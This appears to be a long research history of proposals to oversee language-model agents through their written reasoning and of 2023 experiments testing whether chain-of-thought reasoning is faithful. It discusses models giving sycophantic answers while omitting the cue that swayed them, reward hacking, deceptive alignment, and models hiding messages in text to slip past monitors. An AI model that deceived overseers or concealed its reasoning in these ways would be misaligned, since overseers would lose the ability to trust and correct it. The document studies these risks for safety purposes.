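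Herd thought that such agents would be easier to align because people could state the agents' goals in English. A user could list several goals, including avoiding harm and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. GPT-4 seemed to balance ethical and practical goals much as a well-informed person would. The scaffold could check each plan against the list and call for a human if the plan might violate an ethical goal, change the agent's goals or remove the agent from human control. Herd warned against leaving this judgment entirely to the agent.

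People could also read the agent's transcripts to see what it was planning. Herd believed all this would cost developers very little. Most alignment methods he knew of required a different kind of training, and it was unclear who would pay for it. But people were already building agents from language models because they wanted useful assistants, and keeping an agent on a practical task takes most of the same work as keeping it to an ethical goal.

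This directly answered the objection that readable reasoning would be uncompetitive, but it depended on text remaining the best way to connect the parts. Herd acknowledged that calls to the best models took time and money. He thought this could push developers toward designs that did many things in parallel or stopped using natural language for their main processing.

### Shapiro's earlier architecture

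Herd credited the approach, and the name "cognitive architecture", to David Shapiro. In August 2021, Shapiro announced on OpenAI's developer forum that his book on the subject was out (daveshapautomator, 2021, *Coming Soon*). The book, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, describes how to build a general AI from components and give it guiding principles called Core Objective Functions. In a forum thread with the same title as the book, a reader, frankinstien (2021), summarized the design as two connected loops. The outer loop responds to the environment, and the inner loop is a stream of thought that can reflect on both the outer loop and its own conclusions.

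Shapiro later proposed three goals for such systems: to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe. Herd did not endorse them because he expected them to lead to a world with no humans and many clever, prosperous AIs that do not suffer. Stating goals in English makes them easier to inspect, but people still have to notice what the goals leave out, since an agent might follow them exactly.

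### What Herd conceded

Herd called his proposal incomplete. He did not think it did much to keep an agent's goals stable over time. An agent may also come to interpret its written goals differently as it gains experience, so that "without harming anyone" stays in the file but its meaning in practice changes. Herd suggested adding a goal of keeping one's goals stable, but noted that this could conflict with corrigibility, since an agent that lets people inspect its thoughts may find that they change its goals.

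Capable agents would also write far more than anyone could read, so Herd thought people would need other tools to pick out the dangerous passages. He accepted that nobody knew how much processing went into each piece of text, and that training on human ratings might encourage models to hide information in it.

Misuse worried Herd more. If these agents became as capable as he expected, anyone, including careless or malicious people, could run a powerful one from freely available code. Being able to read an agent's goal would not prevent harm if the person who wrote the goal intended it. In a later exchange with a reader, Herd was torn between optimism about how easy these agents were to interpret and pessimism about a world with many of them, and gave a vague estimate of 50% for the chance of failure.

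### Beliefs and desires as sentences

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), gave a more precise account of why text might make an agent predictable. People predict one another's actions by considering what each person wants and believes. A language agent stores its goals and observations as sentences in a file, and its program gives them to the model whenever the agent needs a plan. The sentences therefore play the roles of desires and beliefs, whether or not the agent has a mind.

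The main example was Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were all language agents. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The language model scored the memories for importance, picked out those relevant to the moment, and drew general conclusions that were added to the list. Each day it used the memories to write a plan for the resident, which it could revise as things happened. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

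Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that written goals avoid two problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over instead. Developers could give a language agent the written goal "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", which a model like GPT-4 would not interpret as flipping a brick.

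The second is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but differs from the intended one. Another system learned to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When researchers put it in a setting with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to understand that spare keys are useless once every chest is open.

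These arguments are convincing about the scaffold, which nobody has to train with a reward, but weaker about the model inside it, which developers do train with rewards. The two philosophers cite evidence that language models trained on human ratings tend to tailor their answers to the user's apparent beliefs. A model could understand the instruction about Lego perfectly and still have learned a different goal in training.

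They also tried to put a number on the reduction in risk. They started from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of four steps that lead from the development of human-level AI to a catastrophe through loss of control:

| | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
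| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They offered the last two columns as illustrations, and the results follow from the reductions they assumed. The lower figure also requires near certainty that language agents will prevail. If the risk stays at 10% whenever developers choose another design, a 1% chance that they do so contributes 0.1%, twice the total in the table.

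### Does the aim sit in the text or in the model?

Herd's case and the philosophers' case both depend on the written goal steering the agent. Editing the goal would test this. If someone changes "hairbrush" to "comb" in the saved goal and the agent buys a comb, the text affects what the agent does. If it still buys a hairbrush, the text only describes an aim that comes from somewhere else. Lanham had suggested the same kind of edit for testing the steps of a chain of thought.

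An agent could pass this test and still have an aim of its own. A model that had learned to seek approval would also buy the comb, and its aim might show only if the order failed and it could claim success without anyone checking. A useful experiment would therefore need to vary both the model's instructions and its chances of being caught.

Herd instead based his argument on the model's training. He described the agent as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears a smiling mask and talks to itself. The monster stands for the language model, which predicts text, and the mask stands for the character whose words it predicts. In Herd's view, the character speaks and uses the tools. The scaffold repeatedly prompts the model to predict a character with the user's goals, so the agent should keep pursuing those goals as long as the model has none of its own. To do harm deliberately,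 the model would have to trick a system that it is part of.

He admitted this arrangement sounded terrifying. Reminders might stop the model from slipping into the opposite character, but he thought wandering thoughts and errors of judgment were inevitable. He also said nobody knew how goal-directed language models were or would become, so the argument's main premise remains uncertain.

Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, defended that premise in *Role Architectures* (2023). Training for prediction makes a model better at predicting each token, easy or hard, and gives it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another. Drexler concluded that intelligence does not entail having goals. But he allowed for an indirect kind of preference that arises through selection, because people keep and copy systems whose results appeal to them. His argument covers training on prediction alone, so it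 doesn't apply to a model that developers have gone on to reward for what its actions achieve.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a future model, "GPT-10", that develops its own goals and is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party. They doubted that it could secretly shape the plan to serve those goals, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent or how the agent works. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing the scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

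This is a good argument against an elaborate plot that needs notes, but a model can be consistent without them. The same weights produce every answer, so a preference trained into them will bias each call in the same direction. A model that favors its own developer's products could choose them at every step of the party plan without storing anything. The claim about ignorance is also doubtful, because an agent works better when its prompts explain the situation. One of AutoGPT's prompts told the model that it could recall past events by thinking about similar ones.

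The two philosophers accepted that the model's internal processing would remain opaque, but pointed out that human neurons are opaque too, and people still predict one another's behavior from their reasons. As extra safeguards, they suggested that a trusted model such as GPT-4 could grade a more advanced model's plans for danger, or that the agent could act only if ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. They thought the safest course might be to improve agents' memory and tools while leaving the model unchanged. When readers pressed them, they agreed that their claims about safety needed empirical testing.

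### Separate roles for proposing, judging and acting

Drexler trusted agents like AutoGPT less than Herd did. In *The Open Agency Model*, he called agents based on language models "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. He noted that models can readily play characters who threaten their perceived enemies or talk of conquering the world. He proposed dividing an agent's work among systems with different roles, as an organization does.

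In Drexler's design, people who want to build a factory give that goal to several models that generate plans, and most of the proposals are thrown away. Other systems compare and criticize the rest and help people choose one. Specialized agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate monitors check the results and help people revise the plan. In the hairbrush loop, one model wrote the plan, chose the actions and judged whether they had worked. In Drexler's design, a planner with a different goal would have to get its plan past critics it didn't control and rely on other agents to carry it out.

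The planners also have to write plans that other systems can follow. Drexler thought that people could usually read the plans too, and that a poorly explained plan should be a good candidate for rejection. He would allow a very capable model in any of the roles, because the safety would come from how the roles relate to one another.

One reader doubted that this structure would keep the whole system safe, even if every part mostly did what people intended. Every part of an organization benefits from a larger budget, for example, so each is under strong pressure to seek one whether or not that helps anyone else. Another reader pointed to companies that do harm even though the people in them are good, and to ant colonies and totalitarian regimes, whose goals are notoriously hard to change even though no single member controls them. Reading each message might not reveal the problem, since every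 one could be a reasonable request.

Another reader defended the design, suggesting that a developer could put each question to 10 or 20 separate models and compare their answers, so that any model that lied would risk being caught. The developer would keep a log and stop using models that people caught. This would take 10 to 20 times as much computing, which the reader thought worthwhile wherever a company would be liable for mistakes. But the comparison works only if the models have different faults. Models that learned from much the same text, or from the same graders, may all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

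*Decomposing Agency* (2024) separates agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, and argues that these need not be in the same system. But it also predicts that parts from different sources will work together less well than parts that developed together, as tends to happen in bureaucracies. If so, developers will be tempted to train the parts jointly, which was Ought's original worry about such systems.

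### Keeping the model's share small

The company Conjecture objected to relying on a powerful language model in the first place. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers normally make AI systems more capable by adding more Magic. Conjecture wanted to build systems with as little of it as possible and to keep track of where it remained. It compared this approach to Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers label any code without that protection as "unsafe".

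Conjecture aimed to emulate the logic of human reasoning without copying the brain. A chess system of this kind would play well for the same reasons that people do. As a test, Conjecture suggested that any plan involving people should work much the same if these systems replaced them. Laws and company rules assume that nobody has abilities far beyond the human range, so they would still work for AI systems that stayed within that range.

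Conjecture described such systems as bounded but not aligned. They would be unsafe to leave unsupervised, and a malicious user could still do harm with them. Conjecture hoped that careful people could use them to solve the harder problems of alignment. A later summary of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI from components, training language models for specific tasks, and using them sparingly.

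Of the 2023 designs, this one deals most directly with the opaque model at the center, but it also gives up the most. Conjecture admitted that it would be a slower path to general AI. It compared its design to the chess program Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialized human work, and the faster path to AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and much stronger. Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so outsiders could not judge whether the method would work.

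### Christiano on steps and end-to-end training

In July 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped set up a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that for any given level of ability, AI is safer if more of that ability comes from a scaffold and less from a larger model. His example was AutoGPT, which pursues a goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly, so the model's estimate of what people would find acceptable affects every step. Nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable score, which a system could learn to exploit.

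A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do the same job. Christiano was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He thought deceptive alignment became less likely when developers optimized smaller models and relied on connections that people had designed. This argument addresses the problem of the opaque model better than Herd's does, because it doesn't assume that the model has no aims, only that a weaker model is less able to act on them.

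Christiano was still unsure whether anyone should speed up work on agents. He guessed that improving agents enough to advance AI by a day now would slow progress by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be done. He also thought a day of preparation later, when AI was more powerful, would be worth about twice as much as a day now, so the loss and gain would cancel out. Better agents would also be somewhat safer, but they would attract more investment to AI in general. He advised against working on agents as a way to improve safety, since others would work on them anyway.

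A reader objected that Christiano was describing only one kind of agent. The reader argued that training on human ratings already rewards short answers, which encourages a model to plan more internally, and that developers would probably go on to train agents end to end in complicated environments. These would still be language model agents, but they would not need to divide their work into steps that people understand. The reader also said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that giving sub-problems to separate model calls had rarely beaten a good prompt.

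Someone else offered a counterexample in Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing code. Its developers had shown that removing parts of its scaffold made it worse. The first reader accepted the example but suspected that scaffolds were popular partly because people outside the labs could not retrain the best models. OpenAI could retrain its models, and the reader thought it would probably use reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

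Christiano replied by predicting that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its performance with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. For questions of any fixed difficulty, he expected written reasoning to become less faithful as models learned to answer them directly. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up questions and hiding the context from each part would help as much as chain of thought had. He also thought that models trained end to end would still use steps that people could understand, at least on the surface.

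In the comments under *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he also discussed how such agents might stay competitive. He guessed that a human-level model with a chain of thought would not be competitive enough. He proposed letting the model solve problems with written steps, then training it to produce the results directly. He preferred to do this by reinforcement learning with process supervision, so that the reward would not depend on an action's outcome.

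This would deliberately move abilities from the text into the weights, and overseers would have to check the longer series of steps the model could then attempt. Christiano considered this about as safe as training by imitation. Another commenter feared that once agents were economically competitive, people would add any optimization that improved them, and the benefits of readable text would disappear.

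### What would have to be true

By then Fabien Roger had already set out the conditions under which written thoughts would be enough for oversight. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023) states three hypotheses about the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks:

1. They will have language models at their core.
2. A single forward pass will not be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
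3. The models will solve complex tasks by writing English, or another language with a large supply of human text.

Roger put the probability of these at about 20% if such AI arrived before 2030. The estimate shows how much Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were assuming. If readable agents removed all the risk in those cases and none in the others, Carlsmith's 10% would fall only to about 8%. The comparison is rough, since some language agents would not meet all of Roger's conditions.

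His second hypothesis avoids the question of where an agent's aim sits. Even a model with aims of its own has to write down part of a dangerous plan if it can't work the plan out internally. Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers, because deeper ones would cost too much to train, and he counted each layer as one sequential step. (Sheffield and colleagues count much smaller operations, so their figures are not comparable.) A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes, or more than 100,000 steps, to think of a complex deception. A model can get the extra steps by writing, even if only one token in ten is useful.

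Roger recognized that the comparison with neurons is only suggestive, since trained networks may use their steps more efficiently than brains do. A model that was extraordinarily good at hacking could also do enormous damage without a plan, by following simple habits such as those a model uses when it writes a story about an AI taking over. Roger thought training was unlikely to produce such habits by accident, since a system earns no reward for carrying out the first 1% of a takeover.

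Lanham wanted written reasoning to include every important step and to cause the answer. Roger thought both requirements were very hard to meet, and unnecessary if the hypothesis holds. A model may skip steps on an easy task or make up a justification afterwards, as long as it can't do the most dangerous tasks without writing some of the real reasoning. Unreliable explanations would then cause false alarms but would not hide a complex plot.

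This holds only if people can understand what the model writes, and Roger did not think that systems meeting his conditions would be safe by default. Training on human ratings could reward a model for hiding useful information in ordinary-looking text, since this would let it reason more without lengthening its answer. He suggested altering the text between steps to destroy hidden messages, even if this worsened performance, and using only forms of training too weak to teach a model a secret code.

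He also described how a safe version might work. Language models would divide a task among other language models, all writing in plain English, and automated tools would summarize the exchanges and flag anything new. For critical tasks, several independent teams of people would inspect each piece of text before it reached the next model. If the system produced a new concept, it would stop until the overseers understood it. This would require much more supervision than AutoGPT's users provided, and agents would lose much of the speed that made them attractive.

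Drexler's design would satisfy Roger's conditions if all its parts communicated in English and none could make a dangerous plan in one pass. But Roger gave a strict version, with small, separately trained agents that each do a limited task, only a 5% chance. One reader put the chance at 90% or more for AI that competes with human professionals, arguing that engineers can't make a system reliable enough to sell unless each part starts afresh and does one well-defined job. Roger expected developers to prefer models that write at length and are trained together. Such training could teach the models to coordinate in ways that people reading their text would miss.

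His third hypothesis was the most likely to fail if training changed. English is far from the most efficient language for a model to think in, but pretraining teaches models to reason in it, and Roger doubted that reinforcement learning was powerful enough to replace it. He warned that with enough computing power, developers might get models that wrote in a language of their own or did not need to write at all.

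## 2023: first tests of whether written reasoning drives the answer

In early 2023, most arguments about readable agents concerned models that nobody had built. Between May and July, researchers published three studies of what existing models did with their written reasoning. The studies addressed the first condition of Lanham's 2022 plan, a way to tell whether a model's reasoning is authentic. She wanted the reasoning to be legible, complete and causally responsible for the answer.

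### Cues that the explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested completeness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2023). They added a cue that should not affect the answer to a prompt, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the model's reasoning mentioned the cue. In one version, they put several solved multiple-choice questions before a new one and ordered the options so that the right answer to each solved question was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. They scored the model on questions where the cue pointed to a wrong option, so any fall in accuracy measured the cue's influence.

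The models often followed the cue and wrote reasoning for the cued answer without mentioning the cue. They also justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. The size of the effect depended heavily on the cue. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, reported that accuracy in Turpin's experiment fell by 4.7 percentage points for the cue in which every answer was "(A)". Both teams found that essentially none of the explanations they looked at mentioned the cue.

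Turpin later helped test a wider range of cues on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). In one example, the model answered a question about oil spills. With a plain prompt, it reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, and chose option A. With a prompt that favored B, it reasoned that oil can break down and increase the supply, and chose B. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive.

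Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The increase was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the answer, 52 when a black square marked the right options in the solved examples and a wrong option in the new question, and 67 when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer. They then read 1,040 biased responses. GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue in 4% of the responses to a suggested answer, 4% of those to an argument, and none of those to most other cues.

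On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 27.2% of all the model's responses contained biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer. An overseer who checked only whether each step followed from the last would have approved them. This is a serious problem for Lanham's proposal, which was meant partly to catch models that give an answer because it will please someone.

Chua and colleagues also tried to remove the problem through training. They had the model answer questions without a cue, then trained it to write the same reasoning when the cue was present. Training with only one type of cue, suggested answers, reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks and from eight other cues by an average of 37%. But it didn't make the model more open about the bias that remained. The trained model mentioned suggested answers in 0% of its biased responses, down from 4% before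 training.

Newer models seem to ignore the simplest of these cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three solved examples with the right answer always in position B. When B was wrong for the next question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. The test didn't measure whether the models would mention a cue that did influence them, and Anthropic reported some negative results on that question when it tested models trained to reason.

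### Tampering with the reasoning

Lanham had suggested in 2022 that researchers could edit a chain of thought and see what happened to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model that had been trained on human ratings. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

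In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four TVs from 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. In its chain of thought, it restated the two facts, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and chose that option.

The researchers first cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and made the model answer from what was left, starting with no reasoning and adding one sentence at a time. If the model chooses 7.2% before it has any reasoning to work from, it probably didn't need the multiplication it would have written. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model produces it after the conclusion is settled.

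They also had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In the TV example, "24%" became "20%". The original model then worked out that 20% of 30% is 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. (Its original answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.) Here the written reasoning clearly affected the answer, since one wrong number led the model to a different option.

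To summarize each test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. They then measured the area between this curve and a line at 100%:

area over the curve = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(x)) dx

Here x is the fraction of the reasoning left intact and m(x) is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same. Suppose a model with a four-sentence chain reaches its original answer 40% of the time with no reasoning, 40% after one sentence, 50% after two, 90% after three and 100% after all four. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area above the lines is about 0.38. A model that always gives the same answer, however much reasoning the researchers remove, scores 0. For each task, the researchers averaged the areas for chains of different lengths, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

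The scores varied widely from task to task:

| Task | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
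| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. A low rate was almost inevitable on ARC Easy. The model was right 96% of the time with or without written reasoning, so at most about 8% of its answers could have changed. Accuracy does not explain the low rate on OpenBookQA, where up to 34% of answers could have changed. On those questions, the model mostly seems to have written an explanation for an answer it could already give.

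A model can also depend on its written reasoning without benefiting from it. On LogiQA, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, the chain of thought lowered accuracy. An overseer might still find such reasoning useful, because bad reasoning that causes a wrong answer shows where the model went wrong.

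### Hidden messages and extra computing time

The text might affect the answer through information the model encodes in its choice of words or punctuation, rather than through its visible meaning, as Lanham and Roger had feared. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model that could not see the question reword the beginning of each chain, then let the original model finish. They did not reword the whole chain because its last sentences almost always stated the answer.

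If the answer changes when researchers reword the chain of thought but keep its meaning, the wording itself may have been carrying extra information, whereas a change after they insert a mistake suggests that the model is using the stated reasoning. Rewording left accuracy about the same on nearly every task, so hidden messages were unlikely to explain why a chain of thought helped. This is good evidence about a 2023 model answering exam questions, but that model had little to gain from hiding messages in its wording, and Roger's concern was about training that would reward doing so.

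Lanham and colleagues' remaining test extended Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots to all eight tasks, using strings that ranged from no dots to the length of the longest chain of thought for that question. The dots never raised accuracy, and long strings slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. At least this model did not use meaningless text for useful hidden computation.

### Larger models relied on the text less

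If a model ignores its reasoning because it already knows the answer, a less capable model should need the reasoning more. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured how often each model's answer with a chain of thought differed from its answer without one. This comparison is equivalent to cutting off the reasoning at the very beginning, and it predicted the results of the longer tests well.

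On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing out their steps, so they may not have been capable enough to use those steps.

The researchers then tested the models on addition, where they could control the difficulty, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models more often gave the same total with and without written reasoning, and each model did so more often on easier sums. So the model's ability relative to the task seemed to matter more than the kind of task.

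This was early evidence for the objection that abilities would move from the text into the weights. Larger networks could more often do sums in their activations that smaller networks had to work out in writing. Christiano predicted the same pattern that month. By late 2026, models could do considerably more without written reasoning.

The measure has a flaw, however. Each question has one right answer, so a model that improves enough to be right both times will also give the same answer both times. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three families of openly available models. They also corrected for another problem, which is that weak models often favor a particular letter whatever the question. They shuffled the options, measured how often a model chose the same letter as before, and divided by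 that rate:

corrected score = (share of answers that match with and without reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that match after shuffling)

A high score means the model relies little on its reasoning. For the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion weights, the correction removed most of the apparent pattern. The smaller Pythia models had seemed to ignore their reasoning because they kept picking the same letter. For Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, larger models still relied on the text less. But across all the models and tasks, the corrected score rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation. Bentham and colleagues concluded that such a simple measure was a poor guide to faithfulness.

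Their result weakens Lanham's claim about faithfulness more than it weakens the worry about abilities moving into the weights. A capable model may accurately describe how it reached an answer even if it could have reached that answer without writing anything down. But an overseer can then no longer rely on the model needing to write out its reasoning. One of the researchers took a similar view in a discussion of the work, and thought the results showed less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, not a clear decline.

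*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the announcement of the two Anthropic studies, suggested using smaller models where faithful reasoning was important. A reader objected that almost everyone would keep using the best model available, and that the largest models were the most likely to be dangerously deceptive. One reply was that people will give models harder work as the models improve, so many will be using them near the limit of their abilities, where the written reasoning still affects the answer. Another was that deceiving people may take more steps than just doing the task, so a model that has to write out its reasoning to do the task would also have to write out the deception.

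That last argument is close to Roger's second hypothesis, and both work only if the deception is the harder of the two. Giving users the answer they seem to want takes very little reasoning, and Turpin's models did so without mentioning it.

### Splitting the question into parts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared factored cognition, Ought's approach, with ordinary chain of thought in a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They used 1,200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

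One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model would reason about this in whatever way it chose and then answer. The researchers also tried two more structured methods:

- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes a sub-question, answers it, and goes on to the next, all in one call. It asked when The Shins formed and answered 1996, then asked when Paramore formed and answered 2004. It had the original question in view throughout.
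- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes the sub-questions, but the program sends each to a separate call that sees nothing else. The model can put the answers into later sub-questions and continue until it has what it needs. A final call then answers the original question from the list of sub-questions and answers.

In the factored version, the call that looks up The Shins does not include the user's opinion that Paramore came first. That opinion can still influence the final call, but that call has to work from answers the opinion did not affect.

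The researchers adapted the tests that Lanham and Turpin had used:

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was "(A)" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
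| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness, though the researchers attributed its gain in accuracy under the "(A)" cue to noise. The suggested answer still lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points. It also has plenty of room for improvement on the test that adds mistakes to the reasoning. The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted reasoning contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Factored decomposition changed its answer about half as often as that, and ordinary chain of thought about a seventh as often.

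Chain-of-thought decomposition barely reduced accuracy and made the model much more sensitive to mistakes in its written reasoning, but it also left the model more easily swayed by a user's suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ranked it as more faithful overall because they gave the groups of tests equal weight. A reader most concerned about sycophancy could reasonably rank it last.

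The researchers also ran a test that they decided not to count. The user introduced themselves as holding some opinion, then asked a related question. Factored decomposition disagreed with the user in 14.7% of cases, against 4.7% for chain of thought. But the models had openly reasoned about what the user would want to hear, so the user's influence was already visible in their text. The factored version probably disagreed more only because its sub-questions left out the user's views.

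### What the extra faithfulness cost

Factored decomposition got 4.2 percentage points fewer questions right than chain of thought, the first measured competitiveness penalty for modular reasoning. Wrong answers rose from 14.0% to 18.2%, a relative increase of 30%. The same model scored 79.7% when it saw solved examples but wrote no reasoning, so chain of thought added 6.3 points and factored decomposition only 2.1. Splitting the reasoning into separate pieces therefore removed two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning in text. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model scored when it answered directly after seeing solved examples.

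Reppert and colleagues had found that breaking up a task improved accuracy, but their baseline method showed GPT-3 a single paragraph. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a model that could already reason well without breaking up the task. Their questions also fit easily into a prompt, so giving the model less to read at once didn't help.

Some of the loss in accuracy came from the model's poor use of the format. It sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, or repeated a sub-question that an earlier call had failed to answer. Training could improve this, and the researchers hoped it would eventually produce models that were both more faithful and more accurate. They had very low confidence that the loss would prove general. If it did, they suggested that developers could reserve such methods for high-stakes work, such as having AI do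 alignment research.

That would suit a developer who already puts safety first, but it doesn't answer the economic objection that Ought's critics had raised. In everyday use, a developer would pay for more calls to the model and get more wrong answers. Nobody had yet measured whether the more faithful reasoning helped overseers catch bad behavior, the benefit that would have to justify the extra expense and errors.

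### Text can drive an answer and still be incomplete

The oil-spill example shows why no single test is enough. When the prompt favored B, the model wrote an argument for B and then chose B. If a researcher cut that argument or reversed one of its steps, the model might well change its answer. The argument would then pass Lanham's tests because it helped cause the answer, but it would still omit the reason the model argued for B.

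Failing a test doesn't prove that a model is deceptive, either. If researchers insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the written reasoning to get the answer, it may have corrected the mistake in the next sentence, or the mistake may not have affected the conclusion. To show that the text is misleading, researchers need evidence that it would lead a reader to expect the wrong behavior in some other case. The biasing tests come closer to this, because anyone who read the model's argument about oil and nutrients would wrongly expect the same answer without the cue.

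Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that even these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because a few sentences can't express everything a network computes. They gave small open models hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the cases where a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. But replacing those chains with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and kind of hint, which means part of the hint's influence passed through text that never mentioned it.

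Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor's hint, Google's Gemma 3 model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while two Llama models did so less than 50% of the time. With hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of the models. The two researchers took the improvement with the professor's hint as a sign that many single chains of reasoning are merely incomplete.

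The distinction is sound, but it is of limited use to an overseer, who has to judge the reasoning that comes with an action before approving it. An omission can hide a bad motive just as effectively as a false statement can. Running the model 16 times might help expose some influences, but it takes 16 times the compute and would still miss those that never appear in its written reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) goes further and argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation.

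As Lanham and colleagues acknowledged, researchers had no independent way to see how a model reached its answer, so all these tests could only rule out particular ways in which the written reasoning might be unfaithful. The models also had no incentive to resist the tests. In 2022, Lanham had worried about a system sophisticated enough to anticipate and evade a test, but nobody tested such a system in 2023.

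## 2022 to early 2025: step-by-step procedures are trained into the model

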